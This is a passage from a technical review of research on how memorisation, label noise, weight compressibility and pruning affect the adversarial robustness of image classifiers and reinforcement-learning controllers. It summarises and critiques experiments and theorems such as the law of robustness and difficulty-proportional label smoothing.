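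A better proof would not remove this problem in general. Paleka and Sanyal constructed a case, with data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, in which a classifier can fit an exponentially large number of noisy labels and still resist almost every attack. The training examples are so far apart that few other points lie within the attacker's reach of a mislabelled one. (Other theorems suggest that fitting noise this smoothly takes a very large network.)

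A classifier can therefore memorise wrong labels without becoming vulnerable. Paleka and Sanyal attribute the strong effect in real networks to inductive bias, meaning the kinds of solution that a network and its training procedure tend to produce. To memorise the cat labelled "truck", a real network probably changes its predictions over a much wider region than a tiny pocket around that image.

Robustness also depends on which examples are mislabelled. In Paleka and Sanyal's experiments, human labelling mistakes harmed it less than random errors at the same rate. This is plausibly because people tend to mislabel atypical images, as Feldman remarked, and those images have fewer ordinary photographs around them.

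### Rare examples with correct labels

Fitting the correct label of the sink dog differs from fitting a wrong label because a slightly altered version of that photograph still shows a dog, so the pocket around it gives the right answer. The pocket does harm only if it extends far enough that an attacker can alter a photograph of a cat to fall inside it. Sanyal and colleagues cite evidence from Yang and colleagues that photographs of different classes are well separated, so a small pocket would rarely be close enough to a photograph of a cat for this to happen.

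Memorising the sink dog also can't lower robust accuracy on that photograph, even if the memorised label is fragile. A network that hasn't memorised it misclassifies it as a cat even without an attack, which also counts as a failure when measuring robust accuracy. Any loss of robust accuracy must therefore come from other photographs.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, studied both groups in CIFAR-100 using adversarial training with a budget of 8/255. They counted a training example as atypical if its memorisation score was above 0.15, which was true of about 40% of the training set. They counted a test image as atypical if at least one atypical training example had an influence above 0.15 on it.

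The two networks trained by Xu and colleagues fitted practically all of the atypical training examples. Under attack, one network still classified about 80% of these examples correctly, and the other about 100%. On atypical test images, accuracy without an attack gradually rose to about 40%, but accuracy under attack stayed at about 10% throughout training. So the networks withstood attacks on only about a quarter of the atypical test images they had classified correctly, compared with about half of the typical ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data, since robust classification takes more examples than ordinary classification and a training set may contain only one example of a rare kind of dog.

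They then trained networks on all the typical examples (those with a memorisation score below 0.02) and varied how many atypical ones they added. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on typical test images:

| Atypical training examples included | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92% | 52% |
| All | 85% | 44% |

Adding the atypical examples made the training set much larger and made the network worse at recognising typical images, both with and without an attack. The gap between the two accuracies grew only from 40 to 41 points, so the atypical examples did little to increase the network's sensitivity to small changes.

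Xu and colleagues blame atypical examples that resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple. A network that learns to call apple-like things plates will make mistakes on ordinary apples. As a check, they measured the average distance between the network's representations of different classes, and report that it fell from 0.66 to 0.59 when they included the atypical examples. However, the formula they print for this distance is the one for cosine similarity, where a lower value would mean the classes were further apart, so this check is hard to interpret.

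In ordinary training, fitting atypical examples did not hurt performance on typical ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training forces a network to rely on more meaningful features, so when it fits an image of a plate that looks like an apple, it learns the apple-like look along with the label "plate".

### What adversarial training memorises

Adversarial training fits fewer training labels than ordinary training. In experiments by Sanyal and colleagues, a ResNet-50 fitted 99.98% of them after ordinary training but only 86.03% after adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. On CIFAR-10, the examples that only the adversarially trained network got wrong had higher memorisation scores than average. They included rare examples as well as mislabelled ones, which may partly explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy.

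Adversarial training can still fit most wrong labels. In another experiment, Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. The adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training examples, 994 of which had random labels. But 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images is 9,000, and about 8,100 of those would have a wrong label, so the network had fitted well over 80% of the wrong labels.

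Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, replaced all the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones. Mądry and colleagues' method of adversarial training with PGD then failed to fit the training set at all. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, reached almost 100% accuracy on the random labels, with and without an attack.

The two methods differ in their loss. TRADES uses the ordinary loss on the unaltered photograph plus a penalty if the network's answer changes when the photograph is altered. The network can memorise the unaltered photographs first and then extend each label to the box around its photograph. PGD training uses only the altered photographs. Dong and colleagues found that its gradients change too abruptly from one update to the next for the network to make progress on random labels. When they mixed in the ordinary loss at the start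 and gradually phased it out, PGD training fitted the random labels too, so the earlier failure came from the training procedure rather than a lack of capacity.

This result also shows why Sanyal and colleagues' theorem applies poorly to CIFAR-10. If two training photographs with different labels were less than 16/255 apart, their boxes of 8/255 would overlap, and no network could defend both labels throughout. TRADES defended nearly all the training photographs, so such pairs must be scarce, though the ten-step attack that Dong and colleagues used may have missed small overlaps. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can therefore seldom move a test photograph onto a mislabelled training photograph. When wrong labels help the attacker at budgets like this, the network must be giving the wrong label to images well away from the photograph it memorised.

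### Robust overfitting

In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test data often peaks partway through and then falls while robust accuracy on training data keeps rising, a pattern called robust overfitting. Long training usually reduces ordinary test accuracy much less, so memorisation may do more harm in adversarial training.

Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the training labels. A standard label gives one class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Some photographs lie close to the boundary between two classes, and an attack moves them even closer or across it, so full confidence in one class is no longer appropriate. Such a label acts like noise, and the network can fit it only by memorising. Adding a penalty against overconfident answers largely eliminated robust overfitting in their experiments. Other researchers have tried sparse training for the same purpose.

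Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, looked for the training examples responsible. They ranked CIFAR-10's 50,000 training examples by how often a network misclassified them during training. The hardest examples presumably include rare and mislabelled ones.

When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 of adversarial training, robust accuracy began to rise on the 10,000 hardest training examples and to fall rapidly on the test set. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest examples did not change, so fitting the hard ones probably caused the fall in test accuracy. Lee and colleagues also trained a network without the 5,000 hardest examples and then attacked it on those examples. It classified almost none of them correctly, whereas a network trained on them reached up to 100% accuracy. The easiest 5,000 showed no such gap, because a network could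 still classify many of them correctly under attack without having trained on them.

### A model of memorised features

Lee and colleagues explain these results with a simplified classifier that adds up weighted features. A normal example has one strong feature, which an attacker can weaken but not reverse, and many weak ones, which an attacker can reverse. A hard example has only the weak features and a memorised feature, which is strong in the training photograph but weak in any new photograph of the same kind. For the sink dog, the memorised feature might be an exact pattern of pixels that identifies that photograph.

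Adversarial training gives no weight to features that the attacker can reverse during training. It divides the weight between the strong feature and the memorised one in proportion to the numbers of normal and hard examples. With 40,000 normal and 10,000 hard examples, the strong feature gets four times as much weight. The memorised feature is weak on new hard examples. It improves accuracy when there is no attack, but an attacker can reverse it, so robust accuracy falls.

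Lee and colleagues also prove that hard training examples lower robust accuracy on normal test examples, but this part of the argument is weaker. Normal examples have no memorised feature, so moving weight to that feature only shrinks the sum that decides the answer. This doesn't change the sum's sign unless the classifier also adds a fixed offset, and a classifier for two mirror-image classes has no obvious need for one. The theory therefore reasonably describes how memorising can fail on new hard examples, but it doesn't convincingly explain harm to normal ones.

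### Removing or softening the hardest examples

The most direct experiment is to remove training examples. Lee and colleagues removed either the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest examples from CIFAR-10, then used adversarial training on the rest.

| Training set | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 50,000 examples | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
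| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest training examples raised robust accuracy by about 1.6 points, while removing easy ones lowered it, as is normally expected when training on fewer examples. Removing the hardest examples also lowered accuracy without an attack by about 2.5 points, which agrees with Feldman's theory.

The benefit depends on how many examples are removed and on the attack budget. Robust accuracy rose as Lee and colleagues removed up to about 20% of the examples, hardest first, and fell when they removed more. In a related experiment with PGD training, removing the hardest 10% raised robust accuracy by 0.76 points at a budget of 8/255 and by 0.68 points at 4/255, but lowered it by 0.34 points at 2/255. Ordinary training corresponds to a budget of zero, so these results give no reason to expect a similar benefit there.

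To separate the effect of the photographs from that of their labels, Lee and colleagues kept the 5,000 hardest photographs but gave them random labels. This lowered accuracy on unattacked photographs but left robust accuracy about the same, whereas random labels on the 5,000 easiest photographs lowered both. Wrong labels did much more harm on easy photographs than on hard ones, which fits Paleka and Sanyal's finding about human mistakes. The results also suggest that the correct labels of the hardest photographs contributed almost nothing to robust accuracy.

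A gentler intervention keeps every example and softens its label. Ordinary label smoothing reduces the probability of the given class from 1 to some lower value, such as 0.9, and divides the rest among the other classes. Lee and colleagues instead soften each label in proportion to the example's difficulty, which they call difficulty-proportional label smoothing. The given class of example i gets the probability

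qᵢ = 1 − (1 − λ)·sᵢ

where sᵢ is the difficulty, rescaled to run from 0 for the easiest example to 1 for the hardest, and λ is the probability for the hardest example. If λ is 0.6, the easiest example keeps a probability of 1, an example of medium difficulty gets 0.8 and the hardest gets 0.6. The program measures difficulty during the first 90 epochs and softens the labels from then on.

The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 under PGD and the stronger adaptive auto attack (A³). On average, uniform smoothing softened the labels as much as proportional smoothing did.

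| Change after epoch 90 | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, A³ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.19% | 56.44% | 51.80% |
| Hardest 10% removed | 86.44% | 56.18% | 52.56% |
| Uniform smoothing | 86.96% | 57.20% | 51.99% |
| Smoothing by difficulty | 87.13% | 58.43% | 54.03% |

The comparison between the two kinds of smoothing is the most informative, because both use the same photographs and the same average amount of smoothing. Concentrating the smoothing on hard examples raised robust accuracy under A³ by about two points more than spreading it evenly. Accuracy on the hardest training examples also fell, so the network memorised fewer of them. Unlike removal, concentrated smoothing caused almost no loss of accuracy without an attack.

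The PGD figures are less reliable than the A³ figures. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, smoothing by difficulty raised robust accuracy from 52.88% to 76.53% under PGD but only from 35.20% to 42.01% under A³. Gradient masking probably explains much of the apparent gain under PGD.

### Vulnerability without memorisation

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that adversarial vulnerability comes from patterns that really do predict the label but are easy for an attacker to change. Lee and colleagues summarise the definitions. Let y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let g(x) be a feature, meaning any number computed from the photograph x. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that

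E[y·g(x)] ≥ t

for some positive threshold t. It is robust if this remains true after the attacker has made the worst possible change within the budget. A useful feature that fails this second condition is a non-robust feature.

An example with invented numbers shows how such features make a classifier vulnerable. One strong feature averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and 100 weak features each average +0.2 for dogs and −0.2 for cats. Each feature varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 84% of the time. A classifier that averages the 100 weak features is right 98% of the time, because their random variations mostly cancel.

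If an attacker can shift every feature by 0.4, the strong feature still gives the right answer 73% of the time, but the average of the weak features changes sign for most photographs and its accuracy falls to 2%. Ordinary training favours the weak features because it rewards accuracy on unaltered photographs. More data wouldn't help, and the classifier can be vulnerable without having memorised any examples.

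One of Lee and colleagues' own results fits this explanation better than memorisation. They trained networks from scratch on only the 10,000 hardest examples in CIFAR-10, or only the 10,000 easiest. With ordinary training, the networks trained on the hardest examples reached a test accuracy of 77.60%, almost as high as the 78.46% reached with the easiest. The hard examples must contain patterns that generalise, because a network that had only memorised them could not have classified so many new photographs. With adversarial training, robust accuracy was 8.68% for the hardest examples, below the 10% expected from guessing, and 39.56% for the easiest. The patterns in the hard examples therefore seem to be mostly ones that an attacker can change.

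Besides wrong labels, Sanyal and colleagues describe another cause of vulnerability: the features a network learns. They trained one network on the 100 detailed classes of CIFAR-100 and then merged its answers into broader classes. It had a lower adversarial error at every perturbation budget than a network trained on the broader classes from the start. The experiment did not remove any examples or correct any labels.

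### How much memorisation explains

In adversarially trained networks, memorisation contributes slightly to vulnerability to attack. Lee and colleagues' baseline network lost 35.4 points of accuracy under attack, and their network trained with labels softened by difficulty lost 33.1, so limiting the memorisation of hard examples closed about 6% of the gap. Preventing memorisation more completely might close more of it, but when Xu and colleagues removed all the atypical examples from CIFAR-100 and tested only on typical images, their network still lost 40 points under attack.

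When a CIFAR-10 network is trained in the ordinary way with 10% random labels, a tiny perturbation is enough to fool it on most photographs. Standard datasets have far fewer wrong labels, yet ordinary networks trained on them usually get almost nothing right under a strong attack at 8/255. Sanyal and colleagues say that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorised noise alone would make them. Non-robust features better explain most of this vulnerability, although the two causes can overlap, since a network may memorise a photograph through its fragile details.

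Memorising random wrong labels therefore does make a network easier to attack, contrary to Wei and colleagues' view that the risk of attack has no obvious relation to memorisation. Nobody in these studies found a harmful effect from memorising correctly labelled rare examples in ordinary training, but they did not test small attack budgets closely enough to rule one out. If the effect is as small as it looks, pruning that closed every pocket around a rare example would leave most of the network's vulnerability. Pruning could help more in a network trained on many random wrong labels, but only if it were heavy enough to stop the network from fitting them.

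## Mathematical arguments about sparsity and sensitivity

Even if most of a network's vulnerability has little to do with memorised examples, pruning may affect it by changing how strongly the network reacts to small changes in its input. This sensitivity is usually measured by the Lipschitz constant. Some theorems suggest that smaller or more concentrated networks are more sensitive, while another seems to show that pruning can't do harm. These results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the weights that remain.

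### How a Lipschitz constant limits an attack

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. Suppose f is a classifier's score for "dog" minus its highest score for any other class, so the classifier answers "dog" whenever f is positive. On one photograph f is 1.2, and L is 2 for changes measured by their overall (ℓ2) length. A change of length 0.5 can lower f by at most 1, so the answer stays "dog". To change the answer, any attacker needs a change of length 0.6 or more.

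The guarantee depends on how one measures the change. An attacker who may move each of 3,072 colour values by 8/255 can make a change with an overall length of about 1.7, which might lower f by up to 3.5. Multiplying every score by ten makes L ten times as large but doesn't change which attacks succeed. The steepest point of f sets L, and that point may be far from any real photograph. A large L therefore doesn't prove that a network is vulnerable, although a small L can prove that it is robust.

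Computing L exactly is NP-hard even for the simplest networks, as Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, so researchers usually calculate an upper bound. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, in which each row holds the incoming weights of one neuron. The operator norm of the matrix is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change. For an ℓ∞ budget, this is the largest row sum, where a row sum adds up the absolute weights in one row. For an ℓ2 budget, it is the largest singular value. (The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches certain perpendicular directions.)

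Many networks apply the ReLU function between layers. This function replaces negative numbers with zero and can't magnify a change, so the product of all the layers' operator norms is an upper bound on L. The bound is usually much higher than L, because the two are equal only if each layer turns the direction it magnifies most into the direction the next layer magnifies most.

### The law of robustness

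*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L of models that fit noisy labels. Fitting n labels normally takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many, where d is the number of values in each input.

Let each label y be a number between −1 and 1, and let σ² be the average variance of the label once the input is known. If there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and someone flips 10% of the labels at random, σ² is 0.36. A model fits below the noise level if its average squared error on the training set is at most σ² − ε for some positive ε. With high probability, every such model with p parameters satisfies

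L ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

up to constant and logarithmic factors. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The p parameters are not extremely large, and a small change in them changes the model's outputs only slightly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. This means that a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its average by t or more with a probability of at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c depends on the distribution of the inputs.
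- The labels contain some noise, so σ² is above zero.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with random labels, about half of them +1 and half −1. Suppose a single function f is chosen before the training data is drawn. If L is small, isoperimetry keeps f close to its average on nearly all inputs, so f can't be near +1 on many of them and near −1 on many others. At least one of these values has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). To fit the data, f must take that improbable value on a fixed share of the n examples, which has probability about exp(−nd/L²).

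A model can represent many functions, and the chance that at least one of them fits is at most the number of functions times this probability. For p parameters, the logarithm of that number is roughly p. The chance therefore stays tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², or equivalently, L is at least about √(nd/p).

For a training set the size of CIFAR-10, with 50,000 photographs of 3,072 values each, nd is about 154 million. A network with 15.4 million weights then has a floor of order √10, or about 3.2. If pruning leaves 1.54 million weights and the network still fits the noise equally well, the floor is about 3.2 times as high, of order √100, or 10.

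The proportions are more informative than the floors. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves a version of the law with explicit constants, including a division by 512. For the CIFAR-10 figures, with c = 1, the largest possible ε and no logarithmic factor, the proven floor exceeds 1 only if the network has fewer than about 590 weights. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, so the true floor may be much higher.

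It's also uncertain how well isoperimetry describes photographs. It holds for high-dimensional bell curves and for points spread evenly over a sphere. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption, but for bounded inputs the lower bound on sensitivity shrinks to about ε·√(n/p), without the factor d. Cutting the number of parameters tenfold still raises this bound about 3.2 times, though from a much lower level.

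Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with results from Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST networks. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached about 95% at around 3 million. If the digits effectively vary in 15 to 150 dimensions rather than 784, nd is roughly 1 to 10 million, which is at least roughly the same range. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative. Among other things, their law concerns training error and ℓ2 changes, while Mądry and colleagues measured test accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks.

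### What the law implies for pruned networks

Pruning raises the lower bound on sensitivity given by Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness only while the pruned network's training error stays below the noise level. Once it no longer does, the law gives no bound. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early could avoid the bound in the same way. In He and colleagues' experiments, the bound is highest in the critical phase, just before networks stop fitting the wrong labels. This agrees with the suggestion that networks in that phase misclassify a wide region around each wrongly labelled example.

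Like Sanyal and colleagues' theorem, the law concerns noisy labels, so it applies less clearly to rare examples with correct labels. The sink photograph always shows a dog, so its label has no variance and adds nothing to σ². Bubeck and Sellke tentatively suggest treating the difficult part of a learning problem as noise. Memorising the sink dog would then also count as fitting below the noise level, but they haven't proved this.

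The count of remaining weights can also understate what a pruned network has learned. Kumar, Luo and Sellke, according to Peter, extended the law to sparse networks in 2024 with an effective parameter count, which includes the information that the pruning mask shares with the training data. Magnitude pruning chooses its mask from trained weights, so the mask depends on the data. A mask that keeps one million of ten million weights can carry up to about 4.7 million bits. Pruning such a network tenfold may therefore raise the lower bound on sensitivity by less than 3.2 times. Bubeck and Sellke show that training a large network first and then teaching a small one to imitate it lowers the bound by at most a logarithmic factor.

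Having enough weights doesn't make a network smooth. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that reaches the lower bound on sensitivity, with a gentle bump around every training example. It must store each example's d values and its label, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, or about 154 million for CIFAR-10. Ordinary training won't necessarily find such a function. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on a simple kind of model that stays non-robust however many parameters it has.

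L can also be large because the function is steep in a few places far from almost all photographs. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit all the labels and still have an extremely small average squared gradient. A result for classifiers by von Berg and colleagues (2026), which Peter summarises, is more relevant to attacks. For a finite collection of classifiers, let p be the logarithm of the collection's size, with p at least n. Any classifier in the collection that fits n examples has an average distance to its decision boundary of at most order p/(n√d), so making p ten times smaller lowers this bound tenfold.

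### Concentrating weight in a few neurons or directions

A count of weights does not capture how they are arranged. Barsbey and colleagues argue that the arrangement matters a great deal, because two layers with the same total size can have very different operator norms. They measure total size by the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights or, equivalently, of the squared singular values.

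A layer with 400 singular values of 1 has a Frobenius norm of 20 and doesn't magnify any change to its input. If the layer instead has only four nonzero singular values, all equal, and the same Frobenius norm, each of them is 10. An attacker who changes the input along one of those four directions gets that change magnified tenfold. The second layer is also much easier to compress, because its output depends on only four input directions.

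Barsbey and colleagues call a layer compressible if a few of its parts account for nearly all of its size. In neuron compressibility, the parts are rows of the weight matrix, so one can delete whole neurons with little loss. In spectral compressibility, they are the matrix's singular values, so one can replace the matrix with a low-rank one, which has few non-zero singular values. The definition uses the number k of dominant parts, the share r of the total that lies outside them, and their spread s, where the smallest dominant part is (1 − s) times the largest. With k = 2, parts of sizes (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1) both give r = 1/7, but their spreads are 0.8 and 0.

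For a layer with h neurons, h inputs and Frobenius norm F, they prove that

largest singular value ≤ (1 − r)/(1 − s) · (√h/k) · F

largest row sum ≤ (1 − r)/(1 − s) · ((√(hk′) + hr′)/k) · F

where k′ is the number of dominant weights within each row and r′ the share of the row's length outside them. Both limits rise as k falls or the spread grows. But a rising upper limit doesn't force the operator norm itself to rise, and these limits can be very loose. In the example with four singular values of 10, the formula gives 100, although no singular value can ever exceed the Frobenius norm of 20.

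A lower limit in their appendix supports the argument better:

largest singular value ≥ F · √((1 − hr²)/k)

For the same example, it gives exactly 10. If the Frobenius norm stays fixed, concentrating a layer in a few directions makes it more sensitive in at least one of them.

Sparsity can also reduce row sums. A row of 100 weights of 0.1 has a length of 1 and a row sum of 10, while a row with a single weight of 1 has the same length but a row sum of 1. Concentrating weight within a row thus lowers sensitivity to ℓ∞ attacks, while concentrating it in a few rows raises it. Barsbey and colleagues found that a penalty favouring individual zero weights could offset the harm from neuron compressibility but didn't help with spectral compressibility. Unstructured and structured pruning may therefore have opposite effects at the same sparsity, and Guo and colleagues' argument that sparse networks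 can be more robust need not conflict with that of Barsbey and colleagues.

To extend the result to a whole network, they multiply the limits for all layers and correct for how well the magnified directions line up from one layer to the next. For a classifier with two classes, this gives

average loss under attack ≤ average loss without attack + δ · L̂ · ‖C‖

where δ is the attack budget, L̂ the resulting bound for all layers but the last, and C the weights of the last layer. They tested it on networks that separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9, varying the rank of the hidden layers. The bound was about ten times higher than the measured increase in loss, but the two had a correlation of 0.947.

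### Attacks on compressible networks

In most of their experiments, Barsbey and colleagues trained networks with increasingly strong penalties that concentrated the weights, then compared the networks without pruning them. This separates the effect of how the weights are arranged from the damage done by deleting weights.

The first experiment used a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons, trained on MNIST with that layer's Frobenius norm held fixed. As the penalty concentrated the layer's singular values, the network tolerated more compression, but its accuracy under attack fell sharply. The attacks lined up more closely with the dominant directions and changed the network's internal representation more. On CIFAR-10, attacks on the ordinary network used all of its 20 strongest directions, while those on the compressible network used only a few. PGD settled on a dominant direction by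 its sixth step, and an attack that could only query the network's scores found one after about 200 steps.

The main tests used AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. For networks without full adversarial training, Barsbey and colleagues used a quarter of the usual budget, or 2/255 for ℓ∞ attacks, so that the networks would not all fail completely. Robust accuracy fell as compressibility increased in fully connected networks, several image networks and transformers. The table below shows results for two transformers pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned with different strengths of the penalty on rows. Each cell gives accuracy without an attack, then robust accuracy.

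| Penalty strength | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Swin Transformer, SVHN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 92.0% / 38.3% | 88.9% / 38.4% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% / 21.9% | 88.0% / 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% / 12.3% | 88.1% / 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% / 11.1% | 87.5% / 8.3% |

The Swin results are the clearest, because accuracy without an attack fell by only 1.4 points while robust accuracy fell by 30. Gradient masking in the less compressible networks is unlikely to explain the pattern, since the gradient-free Square Attack and the full AutoAttack both showed the same trend on a ResNet-18.

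Some networks became slightly more robust at first, especially under a standard penalty that also shrank the weights, before the effect of concentration became dominant and robustness declined. Raising the learning rate also improved robustness at first, but the improvement disappeared once the rows became more compressible.

Adversarial training made all the networks more robust, but the compressible ones remained less robust than the others by a similar proportion. This vulnerability also carried over to new tasks. Barsbey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, froze every layer but the last, and trained a new last layer for CIFAR-10. The more compressible the frozen layers were, the more vulnerable the new classifier was to adversarial attacks.

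They also tested universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool a network on many different photographs. One set of networks had increasingly concentrated rows at a fixed Frobenius norm, and another had an increasing Frobenius norm without any penalty on rows. Both became easier to fool with attacks made for each photograph separately. Only the concentrated networks also became more vulnerable to universal perturbations, as one would expect if they were sensitive to the same few directions for nearly every input. A change that works on many photographs doesn't depend on the pocket around any one of them, so this weakness is probably unrelated to memorised rare examples.

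### What happened when they removed filters

To check whether the results apply to pruning itself, Barsbey and colleagues adversarially trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one with a penalty that made it compressible and one without. They then removed growing shares of the filters in each layer. The compressible network was never more accurate, at any sparsity, than the unpenalised network had been before pruning, with or without an attack. But as they removed more filters, the unpenalised network's accuracy fell much faster in both cases, and the compressible one ended up well ahead.

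Compressibility therefore makes an unpruned network less robust, which is a reason to avoid it when the network doesn't need to be smaller. When many filters have to be removed, making the network compressible first may make the pruned network more robust.

After pruning and fine-tuning, robust accuracy still fell much faster with increasing sparsity than accuracy without an attack. This happened even when the fine-tuning included adversarial examples. Barsbey and colleagues attribute it to another imbalance in the weights.

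Both accuracies held up better under pruning after two changes suggested by their theory. They chose how many filters to remove from each layer by how much of the layer's size would be lost, instead of removing the same share from every layer. They also penalised differences in size among the largest 5% of filters during training. The improvement is decent evidence that the arrangement of the weights matters, though removing equal shares is a weak baseline.

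### A bound that pruning cannot raise

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* contains a theorem that seems to rule all this out. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Here the network controls a simulated machine, and an attacker slightly alters what the network observes about the machine's state. The robustness gap is the reward without an attack minus the reward under the best possible attack. The theorem states that

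robustness gap ≤ α · c · L̃ · ε

where ε is the attack budget, α depends on the size of the rewards and how far ahead they count, and c depends on how random the actions are. L̃ is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. For ReLU networks, it is the product over all layers of

min{ Frobenius norm, √(largest column sum × largest row sum) }

with absolute weights in the sums. Setting a weight to zero can't increase any of these quantities, so pruning can't raise the bound. The proof is correct and needs no assumption about which weights one removes.

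But the bound limits only how much an attack can reduce the network's performance, and it can shrink while the network gets worse. If all of a network's weights are zero, its output doesn't depend on its input, so attacks on its observations have no effect, but the network also can't walk. The paper accounts for this with a separate term for the performance lost to pruning.

The bound is also very loose. In the experiments, each step into the future reduced a reward's value by 1%, actions had a standard deviation of 0.1, and the attack budget for one of the machines was 0.075. These figures give a bound of about 5,900 · L̃ times the largest reward per step. No attack could reduce the total discounted reward by more than 200 times that largest reward, so the bound is informative only if L̃ is below about 0.03. A controller with an L̃ that low would hardly respond to what its machine was doing.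 The paper also gives a tighter bound, based on the network's sensitivity near each state, but acknowledges that pruning can raise this bound.

The experiments used three simulated machines: the one-legged hopper, the two-legged walker2d and halfcheetah. The networks were pruned gradually during training, and four kinds of attack altered their observations. This table gives the results for magnitude pruning, with the unpruned network's score set to 1. The best sparsity is the one with the highest average of normal and attacked performance.

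| | Best sparsity in the paper's text | Best sparsity in its table | Average score under attack | Worst training run under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hopper | 30–50% | 30% | 1.26 | 0.92 |
| halfcheetah | 50–70% | 90% | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| walker2d | 30–50% | 70% | 1.24 | 0.53 |

The average gains are substantial, but each sparsity was chosen after the results of only five training runs were known, which favours pruning. The ranges in the text don't match the table for halfcheetah and walker2d. On walker2d, robustness rose at first but collapsed beyond 50% sparsity, according to the text. The worst run on walker2d scored little more than half the baseline, though the figures for the worst runs come from partly different sparsities. On hopper, pruning helped less against attacks that directly targeted the network's expected reward. The title is therefore true of the certified bound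 but not of the trained controllers.

### Why the theorems are compatible

A small matrix, used here only as an illustration, shows where the two arguments part. Take a layer with two neurons and two inputs, in which every weight is 1:

| | Weights | Frobenius norm | Largest row sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| One row deleted | (1, 1) and (0, 0) | 1.41 | 2 |
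| Remaining row rescaled | (1.41, 1.41) and (0, 0) | 2 | 2.83 |

Deleting a row leaves the largest row sum at 2. This agrees with the reinforcement-learning theorem, which compares a network before and after deletion with the remaining weights unchanged. Rescaling the remaining row to restore the Frobenius norm raises the largest row sum to 2.83. This agrees with Barsbey and colleagues, who compare layers of equal total size.

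When a pruned network is fine-tuned, the remaining weights may grow to make up for the missing ones, or a penalty on large weights may hold them down. The reinforcement-learning paper notes that training steps between rounds of pruning can raise the bound again. Sparsity alone doesn't show which argument applies to a particular network, so one has to measure its weights after fine-tuning.

Even with the remaining weights unchanged, a falling bound can hide rising sensitivity. As a second illustration, consider a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

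f(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.9 · ReLU(x)

For positive x, the two neurons nearly cancel, so the slope is only 0.1. The product of the layers' norms, which bounds the slope, doesn't depend on the weights' signs and is about 1.9. Deleting the second neuron leaves f(x) = ReLU(x), which lowers the bound to 1 but raises the slope to 1, making the network ten times as sensitive.

If the output is an action, such as the force on a joint, the tenfold increase directly helps an attacker. In a classifier, the increase matters less if the gap between the scores also grows. Real networks may well contain weights that cancel in this way, for instance to ignore noise in single pixels. This would fit Hooker and colleagues' finding that heavily pruned networks were especially sensitive to pixel noise, though they didn't test this explanation.

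### Conditioning at high sparsity or low rank

A layer's weaknesses depend on how it treats useful signals as well as on its largest singular value. The condition number of a matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. Suppose a layer doubles changes in one direction and shrinks changes in another to a hundredth, which gives a condition number of 200. If the difference between dogs and cats lies mainly in the second direction, the layer nearly erases it while doubling an attacker's change in the first. A layer with singular values of 2 and 1 has the same operator norm but preserves the useful difference much better.

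Barsbey and colleagues describe two studies that connect conditioning with compression. Savostianova and colleagues (2023) showed that training a network with low-rank layers can increase its Lipschitz constant near particular inputs. Feng and colleagues (2025) found that moderate sparsity can make a network more robust, but that very high sparsity leaves its matrices badly conditioned and makes the network fragile again.

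Worse conditioning could limit how much pruning improves robustness by reducing memorisation. Above 90% sparsity, networks often stop fitting planted wrong labels. If conditioning also deteriorates at that level, a network could lose the pockets of wrong predictions around its mislabelled examples but become more sensitive to attacks on all the others.

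## Attacks on pruned networks trained on ordinary images

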